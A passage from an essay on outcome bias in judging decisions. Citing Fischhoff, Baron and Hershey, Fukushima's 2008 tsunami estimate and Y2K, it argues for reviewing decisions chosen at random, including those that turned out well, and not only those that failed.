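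A household that carefully estimated the risk at 2% and then suffered the catastrophe would pass this review. It can still learn from the result, for instance that it underestimated hunger or that a smaller kit was worth buying. As Fischhoff says, punishing people for surprises in a fallible system is unfair, and it achieves nothing if nobody then improves the system.

The procedure is also useful when nothing has gone wrong. Baron and Hershey note that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. If Fukushima Daiichi had reached retirement without a large tsunami, almost nobody outside TEPCO would have asked about the 2008 estimate, although the decision to wait would have been the same. Officials whose decisions are reviewed only after failures also learn that they need to defend themselves only against disasters. Each year an agency could ask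 the same four questions about a few decisions chosen at random from all those it has made, including those followed by an uneventful season or, as after the Y2K repairs, a quiet New Year.
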